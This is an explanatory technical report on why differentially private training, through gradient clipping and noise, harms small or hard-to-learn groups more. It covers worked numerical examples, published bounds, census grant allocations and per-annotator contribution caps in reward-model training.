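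## Why do clipping and noise hurt small groups more?

In ordinary training, a small group's large gradients partly make up for its few examples. The model learns common patterns first and keeps getting the group's examples wrong, so each one changes the parameters more than an example the model already gets right. Clipping removes most of this extra influence. Noise then hides much of the signal that is left, while a large group has enough examples in each batch for its signal to remain clear. Gradients can also be large for reasons other than group size, which is why a large group is sometimes hurt more.

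### Clipping and noise tested separately

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked for the cause in their experiment on handwritten digits, keeping only 500 of the 5,851 training images of 8s. They trained the same small network with and without clipping (at a bound of 1) and with and without noise (standard deviation 0.8). They also recorded the length of the average gradient of the 8s before any clipping.

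| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Average gradient of the 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97% | 12 at first, below 1 after 10 passes over the data |
| Clipping only | 93% | 116 at first, below 20 after 50 passes |
| Noise only | 93% | High at first, then drops quickly |
| Both | 77% | Reaches 170, still 110 after 60 passes |

Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on the 8s by four points. Together they lowered it by 20 points, well over the eight that would result if the two effects added up. Accuracy on the 2s, a class of normal size, fell only from 99% to 98%.

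Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conjecture that noise alone does little harm because the gradients of the 8s are long enough to outweigh it. With clipping alone, the gradients are short but no noise hides them, so the model still learns the 8s, only more slowly. With both, the gradients are short and the noise is about as large. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because a gradient of length 110 after 60 passes means that the model is still badly wrong about many 8s and that its steps are not correcting this. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, finding that clipping and noise jointly keep a model from memorising informative but rare examples.

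The privacy guarantee needs both, however, so a developer can't avoid the problem by dropping one of them.

The experiment may overstate the effect of rarity, because the 8s were hard to classify as well as rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose them because the ordinary model misclassified them more often than any other digit, confusing them with 9s and 3s.

### One batch of 256

The training set had 54,649 images, so a random batch of 256 contains on average about 2.3 images of 8s and 28 of 2s. About one batch in ten contains no 8s. Clipping limits each image's gradient to a length of 1, so even if all the gradients of a class pointed in the same direction, they would add up to at most 2.3 for the 8s and 28 for the 2s in an average batch. The noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 0.8, so the largest possible signal is about 3 times the noise for the 8s and 35 times for the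 2s.

In practice, the gradients of a class point in many directions and partly cancel. If only a tenth of each gradient's length lay along the direction that improves the model on that class, the ratios would be 0.3 for the 8s and 3.5 for the 2s, and only the 2s would still stand out from the noise in a single step.

Noise partly averages out over many steps. If the gradients stayed the same, the signal would grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise would grow only with the square root of that number. The 8s would then need about 140 times as many steps as the 2s to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio, and every step uses some of the privacy budget.

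Clipping also reduces the influence of the 8s relative to the 2s, because it removes the larger gradients the 8s had from being poorly learned. Early in training without clipping or noise, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the well-represented classes. Suppose every 8 has a gradient of length 12, every 2 has one of length 3, and the gradients within each class are aligned. Before clipping, the 8s' gradients add up to a length of 2.3 × 12, or about 28, and the 2s' gradients add up to 28 × 3, or 84, which is three times as large. After clipping to length 1, each total depends only on the number of images. The totals are then 2.3 for the 8s and 28 for the 2s, which is about twelve times as large.

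Raising the clipping bound reduces clipping, but the noise has to grow with the bound. The table repeats the calculation for three bounds, with noise set to 0.8 times each bound.

| Clipping bound | Noise | Pull of the 8s | Pull of the 2s | 8s relative to noise | 2s relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 28 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 84 | 2.9 | 35 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 28 | 84 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

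A bound of 12 restores the original balance between the classes by making the signal of the 2s noisier, while the signal of the 8s is no clearer than before. This may be why Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov could not fix the problem by tuning. They tried several combinations of bound and noise at each privacy level, and even the best left a gap of at least 20 points between the digits, compared with less than 3 points without privacy.

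Larger batches help. A batch of 1,024 contains about nine 8s, which raises their largest possible ratio to almost 12. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, because each step used a larger share of the data.

Xu and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. They used Laplace noise and treated each gradient as a single number. If group k has $b_k$ examples in the batch, the expected error in its average gradient is at most

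$$\frac{1}{b_k}\cdot\frac{C}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{b_k}\sum_{i}\max(0,\,|g_i|-C).$$

The first part is the noise divided among the group's examples, so it grows as the group shrinks. The second is the average length that clipping cuts off, which depends on how long the gradients are and not directly on how many there are. With C = 1 and an average noise of 0.8, the noise part is about 0.3 for the 8s and 0.03 for the 2s, and the clipping part is 11 and 2, respectively. Xu and colleagues also proved that the true error is at least half of this bound, so the bound is a reasonable estimate of the error.

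### A clipping term and a noise term

An error in the gradient matters only if it makes the model worse for the group. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, therefore analysed the group's loss, which is the penalty that training tries to minimise. For a reward model, the loss on a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. A group's excess loss is its expected loss under the private model minus its loss under the best non-private one. Tran and colleagues approximated how much one step of DP-SGD adds to the loss of group a, compared with an ordinary step, and split the result into two terms:

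$$R_a^{\text{clip}}=\eta\,\langle g_a,\,g-\bar g\rangle+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb E[\bar g_B^{\top}H_a\,\bar g_B]-\mathbb E[g_B^{\top}H_a\,g_B]\Big)$$

$$R_a^{\text{noise}}=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_a)\,\frac{\sigma^2C^2}{|B|^2}$$

- η is the learning rate, C the clipping bound, σ the noise multiplier and |B| the batch size.
- $g_a$ is the average gradient of group a, and g is the average over all the data. A bar marks the same average after clipping, and the subscript B marks the average over one batch.
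- ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two gradients number by number and adds up the products. The result is large when both are long and point the same way.
- $H_a$, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the group's loss curves around the current parameters. Tr adds up its diagonal, which gives the total curvature over all directions.

Tran and colleagues omit |B|² from the noise term, although their algorithm divides the noise by the batch size. The missing factor is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect comparisons between groups.

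The first part of the clipping term usually matters more, because the learning rate is small and the second part contains its square. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and a dataset has ten examples. Nine examples belong to a large group and have the gradient (3, 0), and one belongs to a small group and has the gradient (0, 12). The average gradient is (2.7, 1.2). Clipping each gradient to length 1 changes the average to (0.9, 0.1). A step reduces a group's loss by approximately η⟨g_a, g⟩. For the small group, ⟨g_a, g⟩ is 12 × 1.2 = 14.4 before clipping and 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 after. For the large group, it is 8.1 before and 2.7 after. Clipping thus cuts the small group's progress by more than nine tenths and the large group's by two thirds.

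The noise term depends on curvature because noise is as likely to push the parameters one way as the other. On a straight slope, the resulting increases and decreases in loss cancel on average. At the bottom of a valley, a push in either direction raises the loss, and raises it more in a narrow valley than in a wide one. A push of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1, and 0.04 if it is 8.

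Tran and colleagues show that the curvature for an example depends on the length of its feature vector and how close it lies to the decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided. For a linear reward model, the same calculation gives p(1 − p) times the squared length of the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, where p is the predicted probability of the chosen answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model predicts an even split and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so noise does about 25 times as much damage to the undecided comparison if the feature differences are equally long. Clipping does the most damage to comparisons on which the model is confidently wrong, because these have the largest gradients. A minority is therefore more exposed to noise when the model hasn't yet learned to predict its choices, and more exposed to clipping when the model predicts that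 it will choose as the majority does.

The split covers only one training step. The non-private and private models take different paths through training, so adding up the terms across steps does not show how much each contributes to the final loss.

Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which clipping must cost group a more than group b. It requires the loss to be convex, meaning that it has a single valley, as it does for a linear reward model but not for most neural networks. If $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the groups' shares of the data, the condition is

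$$\lVert g_a\rVert\Big(p_a-\frac{p_a^2}{2}\Big)\;\ge\;\frac52C+\lVert g_b\rVert\Big(1+p_b+\frac{p_b^2}{2}\Big).$$

With C = 1 and an average gradient of length 3 for group b, a group that supplies 90% of the data meets the condition if its own average gradient has a length of about 12. A group that supplies 1% would need a length of about 1,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a group that fails it may still lose more. Small groups are therefore not necessarily safer, and the condition is almost uninformative for very small ones.

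### Does the change of direction matter most?

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping does serious harm by turning a batch's average gradient away from the groups with long gradients, which no learning rate can undo. Clipping also shortens the average, but they consider this minor because a higher learning rate can make up for it.

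In the ten-example dataset, clipping shortened the average gradient from 2.96 to 0.91. If the developer raises the learning rate by a factor of 3.26 to compensate, the step regains its original length but changes from (2.7, 1.2) to (2.94, 0.33), which is almost entirely in the direction that helps the large group. The large group's progress is then 8.8, slightly more than the 8.1 it had without clipping, while the small group's progress falls from 14.4 to 3.9.

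To test this, Esipova and colleagues trained two models on the digits with few 8s and added no noise. Each step in training the first model had the direction of the ordinary gradient and the length of the clipped one. The second model's steps had the clipped direction and the ordinary length.

| Error introduced | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
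| Wrong direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The wrong direction did more harm to both digits, especially to the 8s. However, the comparison doesn't include a model with neither error. In Esipova and colleagues' main experiment on these digits, even the non-private model recognised only 84.3% of the 8s, so the settings must have been different and the accuracies in the two experiments aren't comparable.

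They also measured the angle between each group's gradient and the batch average, and proved that if clipping worsens this angle sufficiently more for one group than for another, that group must lose more from the change of direction. On the Adult income records, their bound closely followed the actual difference between the groups. Because the bound behind Tran and colleagues' condition uses the lengths of the gradients but not their directions, it was negative throughout training even though one group was losing more from clipping.

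Esipova and colleagues think the change of direction is also worse than the noise. Noise is random, so much of it cancels over a long training run, while clipping turns the gradient away from the same group again and again. Their corrected algorithm is better evidence than this argument. It mostly preserves the direction, and it narrowed the gap between the digits at the same ε, though it did not close it. The change of direction is probably the most harmful part of clipping. The claim that it is worse than the noise is only partly convincing, because clipping alone also changed the direction in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, yet the 8s lost only four of the 20 points without noise.

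The division of harm between length and direction is also somewhat arbitrary. Turning a long step does more damage than turning a short one, so the harm assigned to each error depends on whether the calculation shortens or turns the gradient first. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

Clipping alone can cause a lasting distortion in a reward model. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the model can fit this pair freely. Suppose also that the difference between the two answers' feature vectors has length 1. The gradient from each comparison then has a length equal to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. Ordinary training stops when the gradients from the two groups cancel, which happens when the model predicts that 90% prefer A, because 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9.

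Now let C = 0.3. Clipping shortens the ten dissenters' gradients from 0.9 to 0.3, so their total pull can't exceed 3. The majority's pull equals this when the model gives answer B a probability of 3.3%, because 90 × 0.033 is about 3. The model therefore predicts that 97% of annotators prefer A, and A's lead in reward grows from 2.20 to 3.37 points. Answer A still ranks first, but the dissenting view now looks a third as common as it is. A clipping bound of at least 0.9 would correct this, but more data would not, since 90,000 annotators against 10,000 would give the same result.

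### Why a large group can lose more

A group's gradients can also be long because the group is complex, meaning that its outcomes are hard to predict from the features the model uses. The model keeps getting many of the group's examples wrong, even when the group is large, so clipping keeps shortening their gradients.

Xu and colleagues give this explanation for why men lost more accuracy than women in both sets of census records, although men were not the smaller group in either. Tran and colleagues also report that a group's share of the data did not seem to play a major part in their experiments, which compared groups that differed in other ways too. For the handwritten digits, however, Xu and colleagues think the 8s had long gradients mainly because there were few of them.

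However, a group's gradients will stay long if private training fails to learn the group for any reason, so their length at the end of training doesn't prove that clipping caused the failure. The gradients of the 8s in ordinary training are better evidence, because they were four times as long even without clipping or noise.

Groups that a model easily mistakes for other groups face a similar risk. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) calls these groups "confusable" and treats them as at risk alongside minorities. The 8s were both rare and confusable. Reptiles may have been the exception among the smaller wildlife photo classes because they were easy to tell apart from other animals.

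The same could happen among annotators. Suppose 900 annotators choose the medically more accurate answer, which is hard to judge from the model's features, and 100 always choose the shorter one. Length is easy to learn, so the model will soon predict the 100 well on pairs where only length matters, and their gradients will become small. Privacy may then reduce the model's accuracy more for the larger group.

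Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, combine size and complexity in one formula without assuming that the loss is convex. They study a small image classifier in which every image consists of one useful patch and one patch of random variation. Their upper limit on a group's loss includes a privacy term that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\Lambda\,F},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{C}{\lVert u\rVert+s\sqrt d},\qquad F=\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\sigma_n}.$$

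Here γ is the group's share of the data, and u is the feature that identifies its class. The random patch has d numbers with standard deviation s, so its typical length is $s\sqrt d$. The privacy noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n$. Λ is small when the gradients are long compared with the clipping bound, and F measures how far the useful feature stands out from the noise.

All else equal, a group with 1% of the data has a privacy term ten times as large as a group with 10%. A weak feature or a lot of irrelevant variation also raises the term, and either can outweigh the benefit of a large share. Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected loss that depends on the group's share and the strength of its feature, so the pattern isn't just the result of a loose upper limit. In their network, longer inputs do harm if the extra length comes from irrelevant variation but help if it comes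 from the feature that identifies the class, which qualifies Tran and colleagues' finding that longer inputs mean more harm.

For a fixed privacy budget, the noise added at each step must grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the privacy term grows at the same rate. This agrees with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's finding that longer training did not close the gap.

### When must the effect be small?

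Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove that for some models the effect has to be small. Their argument has two steps. First, two models with similar parameters must have similar accuracy on any group, provided that few of the group's examples lie near the decision boundary. They measure this with the confidence margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the margin is large in either direction, a small change in the parameters can't change the prediction. Second, private training moves the parameters only a limited distance from the best non-private ones. The resulting limit on the change in a fairness measure for group k has the form

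$$\text{constant}\times\chi_k\,\frac{\sqrt{p}}{n\,\varepsilon},$$

apart from some logarithmic factors. Here p is the number of parameters and n the number of records. The factor $\chi_k$ is large if many of the relevant examples have small margins.

Mangold and colleagues calculated the limit for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with men and women as the groups. At ε = 1, the limit holds with 99% probability.

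| Data | Training records | Largest change in accuracy gap | Largest change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of celebrity photographs | 182,339 | 9.8 points | 4.9 points |
| American census records | 1,498,050 | 0.26 points | 0.13 points |

The accuracy gap here is the difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The actual changes in Mangold and colleagues' experiments were smaller than these limits. The limit was informative at ε = 1 with about 100,000 records or more, and even at ε = 0.1 with all the census records.

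The limit soon becomes uninformative for smaller datasets or larger models. The factor √p/n is roughly 350 times as large for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit classifier, which has 431,000 parameters, as for the celebrity data. The limit doesn't apply to that classifier anyway, because the second step of the proof requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upward from a single minimum. Under annotator-level protection, n would be the number of annotators, not the number of comparisons, so a dataset with 50,000 comparisons from 1,000 people would be far too small for the limit to be informative.

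The limit applies only to the error that privacy adds. If the non-private model already makes confident but poor predictions of a minority's choices, the private one will do about the same. Mangold and colleagues stress that their result does not guarantee fairness.

It also leaves out the effect of clipping. Mangold and colleagues assume that no gradient exceeds a known length, so their version of DP-SGD adds noise without clipping. The harm from noise disappears with enough data, but clipping can leave a bias however large the dataset is, as it did for the ten dissenting annotators. A developer with many annotators and a linear reward model can avoid this bias by limiting the length of the feature lists in advance and setting C high enough that no gradient exceeds it. This requires more noise, but its harm shrinks as the number of annotators grows.

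## How small can a group be before a private system cannot learn from it?

The minimum size depends mainly on the privacy budget and on how much the system has to learn. When a whole group agrees on a single question, a private system needs 47 people at ε = 0.1 to get the answer right 95% of the time, five people at ε = 1, and one at ε = 8. If nobody has listed the group in advance, the system needs about 14 people at ε = 1. DP-SGD often fails to learn from much larger groups because of how the algorithm works, not because of the definition of differential privacy.

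### What the definition forbids

The guarantee for one person implies a weaker guarantee for a group. Suppose k annotators change their data one after another. With δ = 0, each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so all k changes together can multiply it by at most e^(kε):

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Suppose a reward model would otherwise rank an answer first with probability 10%. At ε = 0.1, five annotators can multiply this probability by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises it to 16.5%. Fifty annotators can multiply a small probability by up to e^5, or about 148, and the upper bound on the 10% becomes 99.4%. At ε = 8, there is almost no limit on how much even one annotator can change the probability.

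Here k counts whatever the guarantee protects, so under label-level protection five annotators with 50 labels each have k = 250.

The same reasoning shows how many people a system needs to learn one preference. Suppose an even number s of annotators all prefer answer A to answer B, nobody else has judged this pair, and the company's private method treats the two answers alike. If the annotators had split evenly, the method would have picked each answer half the time. Moving from an even split to a unanimous vote for A means changing s/2 labels, and each change can reduce the probability of picking B by a factor of at most e^ε. The method therefore still picks the wrong answer with probability at least

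$$\tfrac12\,e^{-\varepsilon s/2}.$$

A company that holds the true labels can achieve exactly this error by counting the votes for A, adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and picking A if the result is above s/2. Randomised response needs more people because it adds noise to each label separately. The table shows the smallest unanimous group for which each method is right at least 95% of the time.

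| ε | One noisy count | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 people | about 1,080 people |
| 1 | 5 people | 11 people |
| 8 | 1 person | 1 person |

At ε = 0.1, the definition of differential privacy prevents a system from reliably learning the preference of 20 people, but the difference between 47 and 1,080 comes from the choice of algorithm.

A reward model has to learn many preferences at once, which takes more people. Suppose the members of a group agree on 100 unrelated questions, each with two possible answers, and the guarantee covers everything an annotator contributes. There are 2^100 possible combinations of answers. If the group's data were replaced with something neutral, the system would learn at least one of these combinations with a probability of 2^−100 or less. A group of k people can raise that probability to at most e^(kε) × 2^−100. For the system to get all 100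 answers right at least half the time, whatever the combination, kε must be at least 99 × ln 2, or about 69. The group therefore needs at least 69 people at ε = 1 and at least nine at ε = 8.

For a group of 50 at ε = 8, this limit applies only when there are more than 578 unrelated questions. If such a group loses accuracy on a few simple preferences, the algorithm is the cause.

### A class with only 50 images

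In the experiment on handwritten digits, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov usually included 500 images of the digit 8 in the training data. When they used only 50, DP-SGD could not learn the class at any ε below 10.

This result arises because DP-SGD makes poor use of a group of only 50 images. A random batch of 256 contains 0.24 of them on average, so about four batches in five contain none, but DP-SGD adds noise to all 431,000 parameters on every batch. The group guarantee can't explain the result, because at the main experiment's ε of 6.23 it allows 50 images to multiply the probability of an outcome by as much as e^311.

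The non-private model also did worse with fewer 8s, so privacy was not the only cause of the loss. Since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used one small network trained from scratch, 50 is not a general minimum for DP-SGD.

### Noisy counts and public money

Official statistics show the effect of group size more directly, because publishing counts doesn't require training a model. With Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, every count has the same average error, but that error is a much larger share of a small group's count.

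| ε | Average error | Share of a group of 20 | Share of a group of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 people | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1 person | 5% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 0.125 people | 0.6% | 0.0006% |

If 15 people in the group of 20 prefer A, a noisy count at ε = 0.1 shows a majority for B 30% of the time. At ε = 1, this happens 0.3% of the time. If 15,000 of 20,000 people prefer A, it practically never happens at either value of ε.

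The US Census Bureau used differential privacy when it published results from the 2020 census. A census produces many tables, and the privacy budget, ε, has to be divided among them. If each person appears in 80 counts and an agency divides ε = 8 equally among them, each count gets ε = 0.1 and is off by ten people on average. A large overall ε therefore does not ensure accurate counts of small populations.

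Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* describes a simulation in which Pujol and colleagues (2020) added noise to census data and examined three ways of allocating resources. They found that the noise could affect some groups much more than others.

In a talk on privacy, Fioretto described a school grant programme that distributed about $11.7 billion in the 2021 fiscal year. Each district's allotment depends on its number of children aged 5 to 17 and on spending per student. Noisy counts would give some districts up to $42,000 less than they should receive. The districts that lose money need not be small, because rounding negative counts up to zero tends to favour small districts.

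Fioretto argues that the shape of the allocation rule determines who loses, even if the noise is zero on average. Suppose a rule with a cut-off gives a district a fixed grant if at least 20 children qualify, and the agency uses ε = 0.1. A district with 21 such children would miss the grant 45% of the time, and a district with 19 would receive it 45% of the time. A district with 200 would almost never miss it.

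### Groups that nobody listed in advance

An agency with a fixed list of groups can add noise to every count, including the zeros, but a company that groups annotators by the reasons they write down has no such list. Suppose only one annotator rejects answers that assume everyone celebrates Christmas. If that reason appears as a category in the published results, anyone can tell that someone with this objection took part. Without her data, the category would have zero probability of appearing. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, so under the definition, the category can appear with probability at most δ.

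The standard solution is to add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each category's count and publish only the categories whose noisy count reaches a threshold T. A category with one member reaches it with probability ½e^(−ε(T−1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

$$T = 1+\frac{\ln\!\big(1/(2\delta)\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is about 14 people at ε = 1, 132 at ε = 0.1 and 2.6 at ε = 8. This assumes each annotator belongs to only one category. If an annotator can belong to five categories, the noise must be five times as large, and the threshold at ε = 1 rises to about 75.

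The noise makes the cut-off slightly uncertain. At ε = 1, a category with 20 members appears 99.9% of the time, one with 14 members appears 44% of the time, and one with 10 members appears less than 1% of the time. The 12 annotators from the earlier example who always prefer "I don't know" would appear as a category only 6% of the time.

No other private method could do much better for them. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a category with k members appears. Then $p_0=0$, and the definition requires $p_k\le e^{\varepsilon}p_{k-1}+\delta$. Applying this one member at a time gives

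$$p_k\;\le\;\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The definition of differential privacy itself excludes small unlisted groups. At ε = 1, an unlisted category with 12 members can appear at most 9.5% of the time, and one with 14 members at most 70%. Even at ε = 8, a category with two members can appear at most 0.3% of the time, though one with three could appear almost always.

This limit applies to discovering a separate category. The 12 annotators can still influence a shared reward model, and a developer who thinks of their preference in advance can put it on a fixed list. But developers are likely to overlook a rare preference. A private preference-learning method that discards small clusters of annotators has the same problem.

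### Does privacy rule out equal treatment?

In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) studied whether a private classifier can make errors at the same rate for different groups. They argued that differential privacy sometimes makes exact equality impossible, even if the algorithm knows the whole population.

Agarwal found a gap in the proof by Cummings and colleagues. They had constructed a population in which a classifier was supposed to recognise positive cases at a rate of ¼ − τ in one group and ¼ + τ in the other, but according to Agarwal both rates were 1. He replaced their argument with the proof that Ferry and colleagues summarise. It also covers approximate fairness, and it rules out every classifier except those that give everyone the same prediction.

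Agarwal's proof relies on extreme populations. For a classifier that rejects someone in the minority and accepts someone in the majority, he imagines a population made up only of people with these two profiles. In this population, nearly everyone in the minority deserves acceptance and nearly everyone in the majority deserves rejection, so the classifier is wrong about almost all of them. The theorem assumes δ = 0 and requires every classifier the algorithm might produce to be fair even in such populations.

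Agarwal's theorem holds for every finite ε and groups of any size, so it doesn't show that small groups fare worse. He suggests studying more realistic populations and algorithms that are fair only with high probability.

Privacy and fairness can coexist under weaker requirements. Cummings and colleagues also describe a private algorithm that is accurate and approximately fair with high probability. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two private algorithms to equalise error rates. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out that these do not contradict the impossibility theorem, because they allow δ to be greater than zero.

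Part of the conflict exists even without differential privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, any classifier that recognises positive cases equally well in both groups is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the same prediction.

### Why rare cases have to be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) offers a theory in which rarity does matter. He assumes that data contain a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts the label well when the example is in its training data but poorly when the example is left out. Memorisation is measured as the difference between the probabilities of a correct prediction with and without the example.

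The annotator who objected to the assumption about Christmas might represent one user in a thousand or one in ten million. Learning her preference would be useful in the first case and practically useless in the second, but we can't tell which is true from a single example in a dataset of 1,000 annotators. A system that ignores all such examples will therefore ignore some preferences that many future users share.

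Feldman calculated error rates for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With ten possible labels, the best algorithm is wrong about 15% of the time, and the error rate is about seven percentage points higher for an algorithm that doesn't fit these single examples well.

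Differential privacy limits memorisation even if it protects only the labels. If all ten labels are equally likely beforehand, a private model gives the correct label for a single example with probability at most e^ε/10, plus δ. This is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1, but the formula exceeds 100% above ε = 2.3. When δ = 0, the definition gives a tighter limit of e^ε/(e^ε + 9), which is about 53% at ε = 2.3 and 99.7% at ε = 8. For two equally likely answers, the limit is e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the chance that randomised response keeps a label. At ε = 8, the definition therefore allows a model to memorise almost any label, so Feldman's theory can't explain losses at that budget either.

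He also compared groups at ε = ln 6, or about 1.8. The extra error in the last column is a lower bound.

| Group | Examples | Kinds of case | Lowest possible error | Extra error from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large but varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Privacy raises the small group's error more than twice as much as the large group's. But the small group's lowest possible error was already 9.5 points higher because it has fewer examples, and privacy widens that gap by only two more points. The third group shows that variety can have nearly the same effect as small size.

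These results depend on the strong assumptions that all examples of one kind share a label and that the labels of other kinds do not help to predict it. These assumptions may suit an unusual preference that is unrelated to anything else in the data. They suit a minority with one simple, shared preference much less well, because its members' labels help to predict one another. Pre-training could also supply some of the missing information. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

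The loss in accuracy could also be larger than Feldman's model suggests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A system that fails to learn those examples might then also do worse on cases that none of its annotators judged.

### Many small groups at once

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, applied a similar model to fairness. In their model, a few large groups make up most of the population and a great many tiny groups make up the rest. They proved that a private algorithm must often misclassify a group that appears fewer than

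$$s_0=\left\lfloor\min\!\left(\frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon},\;\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}\right)\right\rfloor$$

times in the data. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this covers groups with fewer than six examples. If two labels are equally likely, the algorithm gets such a group wrong more than a sixth of the time. At ε = 1, $s_0$ rounds down to zero, so the result doesn't apply to any group.

From this, Sanyal and colleagues derived a minimum gap between the error on the tiny groups and the overall error. If the tiny groups make up 20% of the population and there are two equally likely labels, this minimum gap is at most 13 points.

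They also state a theorem with a larger gap, at least 50 points, for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01. The theorem assumes that the algorithm never misclassifies a group that appears more than once. No private algorithm can satisfy this assumption if the groups' labels are independent. Changing both labels of a group that appears twice can raise the probability of a prediction from zero to at most (1 + e^ε)δ, or about 4%, but the assumption requires it to rise to 100%. The 13-point result is therefore more informative.

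The worked example uses randomised response at ε = 0.1, followed by a majority vote within each group. A group with fewer than five examples gets the wrong label at least 35% of the time, and a group with more than 6,000 gets it at most 5% of the time. The dataset has 100,000 examples, and 100,000 tiny groups together make up 20% of the population. Each tiny group has 0.2 examples on average, so about 82% of them have none, and even a non-private system could only guess their labels. Much of the gap in error between tiny and large groups therefore comes from a lack of data, not from privacy.

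Sanyal and colleagues also tested private training on photographs of celebrities. They divided the photographs by 11 attributes, which gives 2,048 possible combinations, and treated combinations with fewer than 40 test images as minorities. Stronger privacy widened the gap between these minorities and the average. With a different set of 11 attributes, the minorities were similar in size, but private training did not create the same large gap. A developer who checks annotators by age and region could likewise find no extra loss among small groups, even though dividing the same annotators differently would reveal one.

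## What does a cap on each annotator's contribution do to a minority's weight?

A cap moves a group's weight from its share of the labels towards its share of the annotators. A minority therefore loses weight if a few of its members label a great deal, and gains weight if its members label little. Annotator-level privacy requires some cap, but the developer decides how low to set it and whether it applies to labels or to gradients.

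### Why annotator-level privacy needs a cap

If an annotator may supply any number of labels, no fixed amount of noise can hide her contribution. The developer can't set the noise by the largest number of labels that anyone supplied because, as Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bounding User Contributions*, the guarantee also covers people who might have taken part but didn't, and one of them might have supplied more.

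Record-level protection needs no such cap, but each extra record a person contributes weakens their protection, because privacy losses add up. In the emails from the energy company Enron that Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, at least half of the senders wrote no more than two emails, while one wrote 5,049.

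Chua and colleagues compared two ways of protecting everything a person contributes. With a label cap (which they call Group Privacy), the developer keeps at most k records per person, clips each record's gradient and adds enough noise to hide k gradients. With a gradient cap (User-wise DP-SGD), the developer draws a batch of people at each step, averages the gradients of each person's records and clips that average to length C, so the noise has to hide only one gradient per person.

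The two caps give prolific annotators different weights. Under a label cap of 100, someone with 100 labels still counts ten times as much as someone with 10. Under a gradient cap, the two count about equally, because an annotator's average gradient doesn't get longer as the number of labels grows.

A label cap also discards labels, so rare preferences may be lost. Suppose an annotator supplies 100 labels and an unusual preference affects ten of them. If the developer keeps ten of her labels at random, there is a 33% chance that none of them shows the preference. Under a gradient cap, the developer can draw different labels at each step, so all 100 can enter training, each with a smaller weight.

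### Prolific minorities and occasional minorities

Suppose 20 annotators share a minority view and supply 500 labels each, while 2,000 others supply 50 each. The minority has 10,000 of the 110,000 labels, or 9.1%. A cap of 50 labels per annotator doesn't affect the others but cuts the minority to 1,000 of 101,000 labels, or 1.0%, which is also its share of the annotators.

If 200 minority annotators supply 10 labels each and 1,800 others supply 100 each, the minority supplies 2,000 of the 182,000 labels, or 1.1%. A cap of 10 labels per annotator keeps all of the minority's labels but cuts the others' from 180,000 to 18,000. The minority's share of the labels rises to 10%, the same as its share of the annotators.

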